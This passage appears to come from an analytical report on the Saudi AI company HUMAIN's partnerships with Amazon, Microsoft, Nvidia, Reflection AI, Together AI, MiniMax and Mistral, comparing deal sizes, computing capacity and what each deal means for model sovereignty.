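Amazon's AWS would operate inside a HUMAIN project and also sell through it. In November 2025 the two companies announced plans to install and manage up to 150,000 AI chips in a Riyadh data centre that they call an "AI Zone". At the density used above, that many chips would need about 350 MW, three-quarters of the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026. The US government has approved less than a quarter of that number of chips for HUMAIN, so the full plan would need further American licences.

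HUMAIN and Amazon describe the project's 150,000 chips differently. In an announcement about its partnership with Nvidia, HUMAIN counts them all as Nvidia's, while Amazon includes its own Trainium chips. Using Trainium would make the project less dependent on Nvidia, but it would still depend on the United States as much as before, since Amazon is also American.

Customers would access models through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many developers and manages the servers. The Riyadh bank could choose a model for its assistant in an afternoon and switch to another later. But it would usually not receive a copy of the weights, and an American company would run the service. By Mistral and HUMAIN's definition of sovereignty, the bank would control little beyond where its data is stored. HUMAIN (2026) nevertheless describes the general cloud region that AWS is building in Saudi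 Arabia as "sovereign-by-design".

HUMAIN also joined Amazon's programme for reselling AWS services, and AWS agreed to help develop ALLaM. In May 2026 the two companies extended the collaboration to HUMAIN ONE, which runs on AWS and which they intend to sell worldwide. AWS's Saudi region had not yet opened.

In May 2025, AWS and HUMAIN announced a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion in infrastructure, AWS services and training, but did not give each side's share. It is unclear whether that sum includes the AI Zone, which they announced six months later. At Mistral's apparent price of $60,000 per chip, 150,000 Nvidia chips would cost $9 billion, excluding buildings.

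### Microsoft and Nvidia

Microsoft's deal with HUMAIN is mainly meant to bring HUMAIN's model, ALLaM, to foreign customers rather than to bring foreign models to Saudi Arabia. On 26 August 2026, two days after the Mistral announcement, the companies said they intended to offer ALLaM through Microsoft's Foundry service and to let organizations build agents with it in Microsoft 365 Copilot. HUMAIN's specialists would work with Microsoft's engineers at customers' offices. The deal would give ALLaM a much larger potential market than HUMAIN could easily reach alone, and would put it in the same catalogue as Mistral's Medium 3.5.

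The wording is about as noncommittal as Mistral's. HUMAIN (2026) gives no price or launch date, and the companies only "intend to explore" working together on infrastructure. Microsoft needs HUMAIN's data centres less than Mistral does because it has its own in Saudi Arabia, which Microsoft (2026) said in February would be ready for customers from the fourth quarter.

Nvidia supplies models as well as chips. In November 2025, HUMAIN said it would use Nvidia's open Nemotron models to train HUMAIN Chat, whose main model is ALLaM, but it did not explain how. Developers commonly use a strong open model to generate training examples for another model or to grade its answers, and HUMAIN may be doing something similar.

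Nvidia can give models away because they create demand for its chips. In the same announcement, HUMAIN said it planned to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. Mistral has no chips to sell, so it has to make money by charging for its models, its engineers' time and computing.

### Other American developers, and a Chinese one

HUMAIN's closest equivalent to the Mistral deal is with Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open models. In September 2026, the two companies agreed to work together on sovereign AI and on adapting models for Saudi organizations. They also "plan to explore" using HUMAIN's computing to train and run Reflection's models, as Sharikat Mubasher (2026) reported. The Mistral deal is nearly the same, and neither includes an order for computing capacity. Reflection was less proven than Mistral, however. It had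 not released a frontier model to the public by late May, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), although the US Department of Energy and the Pentagon had already made agreements with it.

Together AI, a San Francisco company that runs open models for other developers, went further at LEAP, Riyadh's annual technology conference, by signing a partnership that includes a 250 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. Middle East AI News (2026) reported that the partners project more than $5 billion in annualized revenue during the first year of operation. That looks very optimistic, because at 430 chips per megawatt they would have to rent out every chip for every hour of the year at about $5.30 an hour. The 250 MW may also overlap with HUMAIN's building project with MIS or its next stage with AMD, since each of those is also 250 MW.

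At LEAP, Adobe announced a commitment "worth more than $4 billion" to give more than 27 million citizens and residents free use of some of its design software for a year, according to MCIT (2026). That comes to about $148 per person, so the figure appears to be the retail value of the subscriptions rather than cash. Adobe and HUMAIN are also developing an image generator that reflects Saudi culture.

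MiniMax, the Chinese developer of humain-m3, has so far been only a supplier, with no announced investment and no tenancy. HUMAIN released a preview of the model in September. Investors apparently welcomed the deal at first. MiniMax's Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 11.3% the next day before closing up 1.8%, according to Dou.

HUMAIN also works with Canada's Cohere, but Mistral appears to be the only European model developer with a publicly announced HUMAIN deal.

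### Mistral beside the others

| Developer | Role for HUMAIN | Money announced | HUMAIN capacity | Work on models | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (US) | Tenant, investee, supplier | $3 billion from HUMAIN for shares | More than 500 MW planned, starting with 50 MW | Grok for Saudi users | Shares bought; framework agreement for the site |
| Luma AI (US) | Tenant, investee, supplier | $900 million round led by HUMAIN | 100 MW planned, as part of a 2 GW project | Video models for the region | Shares bought; move of computing started |
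| Amazon (US) | Operator, supplier, distributor | Joint plan of more than $5 billion | Up to 150,000 chips planned | Bedrock; help with ALLaM | HUMAIN ONE introduced; AI Zone planned |
| Microsoft (US) | Distributor | None | Exploring | ALLaM in Foundry and Copilot | Statement of intent |
| Nvidia (US) | Supplier | No price for models | None as a tenant | Nemotron for HUMAIN Chat | Use of models announced |
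| Reflection AI (US) | Supplier, possible tenant | None known | Exploring | Adapting open models | Collaboration announced |
| Together AI (US) | Tenant | More than $5 billion a year in projected revenue | 250 MW planned | None known | Partnership signed |
| MiniMax (China) | Supplier | Price undisclosed | None announced | humain-m3 | Preview available |
| Mistral (France) | Supplier, possible tenant | Hundreds of millions of euros, payer unstated | Exploring | New and localized models for Arabic, voice and cybersecurity | Collaboration announced |

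Mistral's deal is unusual in how much of it concerns developing models together. HUMAIN's large deals with American companies are mainly about computing, with models as an addition. Mistral and HUMAIN list models first among their joint work and mention data centres only as something to explore. They announced no purchase of shares, so Mistral has not had to accept Amin's condition.

Mistral is one of HUMAIN's smaller partners by deal value. A deal worth €200 million to €900 million would be about $230 million to $1.05 billion at $1.17 to the euro, and HUMAIN's investment in xAI was three to thirteen times as large. Mistral is also behind MiniMax in delivery. MiniMax announced its work with HUMAIN ten days after the Mistral announcement and had a model ready to try the same day.

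### Hedge or addition

Saudi Arabia has good reasons to want a French partner. The war with Iran made the Saudi government less sure of American protection, and in June the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from advanced American models. If the US did that again, HUMAIN could keep running any Mistral weights it had already installed.

Chinese model weights would serve the same purpose, and the best of them are stronger than Mistral's. But closer work with a Chinese developer could endanger HUMAIN's access to American chips, particularly if that developer wanted to use HUMAIN's computing capacity. Working with Mistral doesn't carry that risk. Mistral's most distinctive value to HUMAIN is probably that it can offer engineers and future models from outside the United States without forcing HUMAIN to choose between the United States and China.

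The rest of HUMAIN's business suggests that it is not pulling away from American technology. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), published two weeks after the Mistral announcement, names eight global partners, all American: Nvidia, AWS, Qualcomm, AMD, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe and xAI. HUMAIN's deals with Microsoft, Reflection and Together AI all came within about two weeks of its deal with Mistral. Soliman told Hancock that HUMAIN wants to stay within the American AI ecosystem.

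Mistral is itself close to that ecosystem. It trains on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia and Microsoft both own shares in it. If the US government stopped chip shipments to Saudi Arabia, Mistral could at most offer HUMAIN time on machines in Europe, which would not help customers whose data has to stay in the kingdom.

Mistral adds to HUMAIN's mostly American portfolio and offers some protection against losing access to models. Yasmine Farouk of the International Crisis Group described the wider relationship to Touitou in similar terms, saying that France fills some gaps while Washington remains indispensable. Nvidia's Nemotron models also offer some protection, because although they are American, HUMAIN can keep using the weights it has downloaded whatever Washington decides. A French supplier matters more for access to future models and to people who know how to adapt them, which HUMAIN cannot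 secure by downloading weights now.
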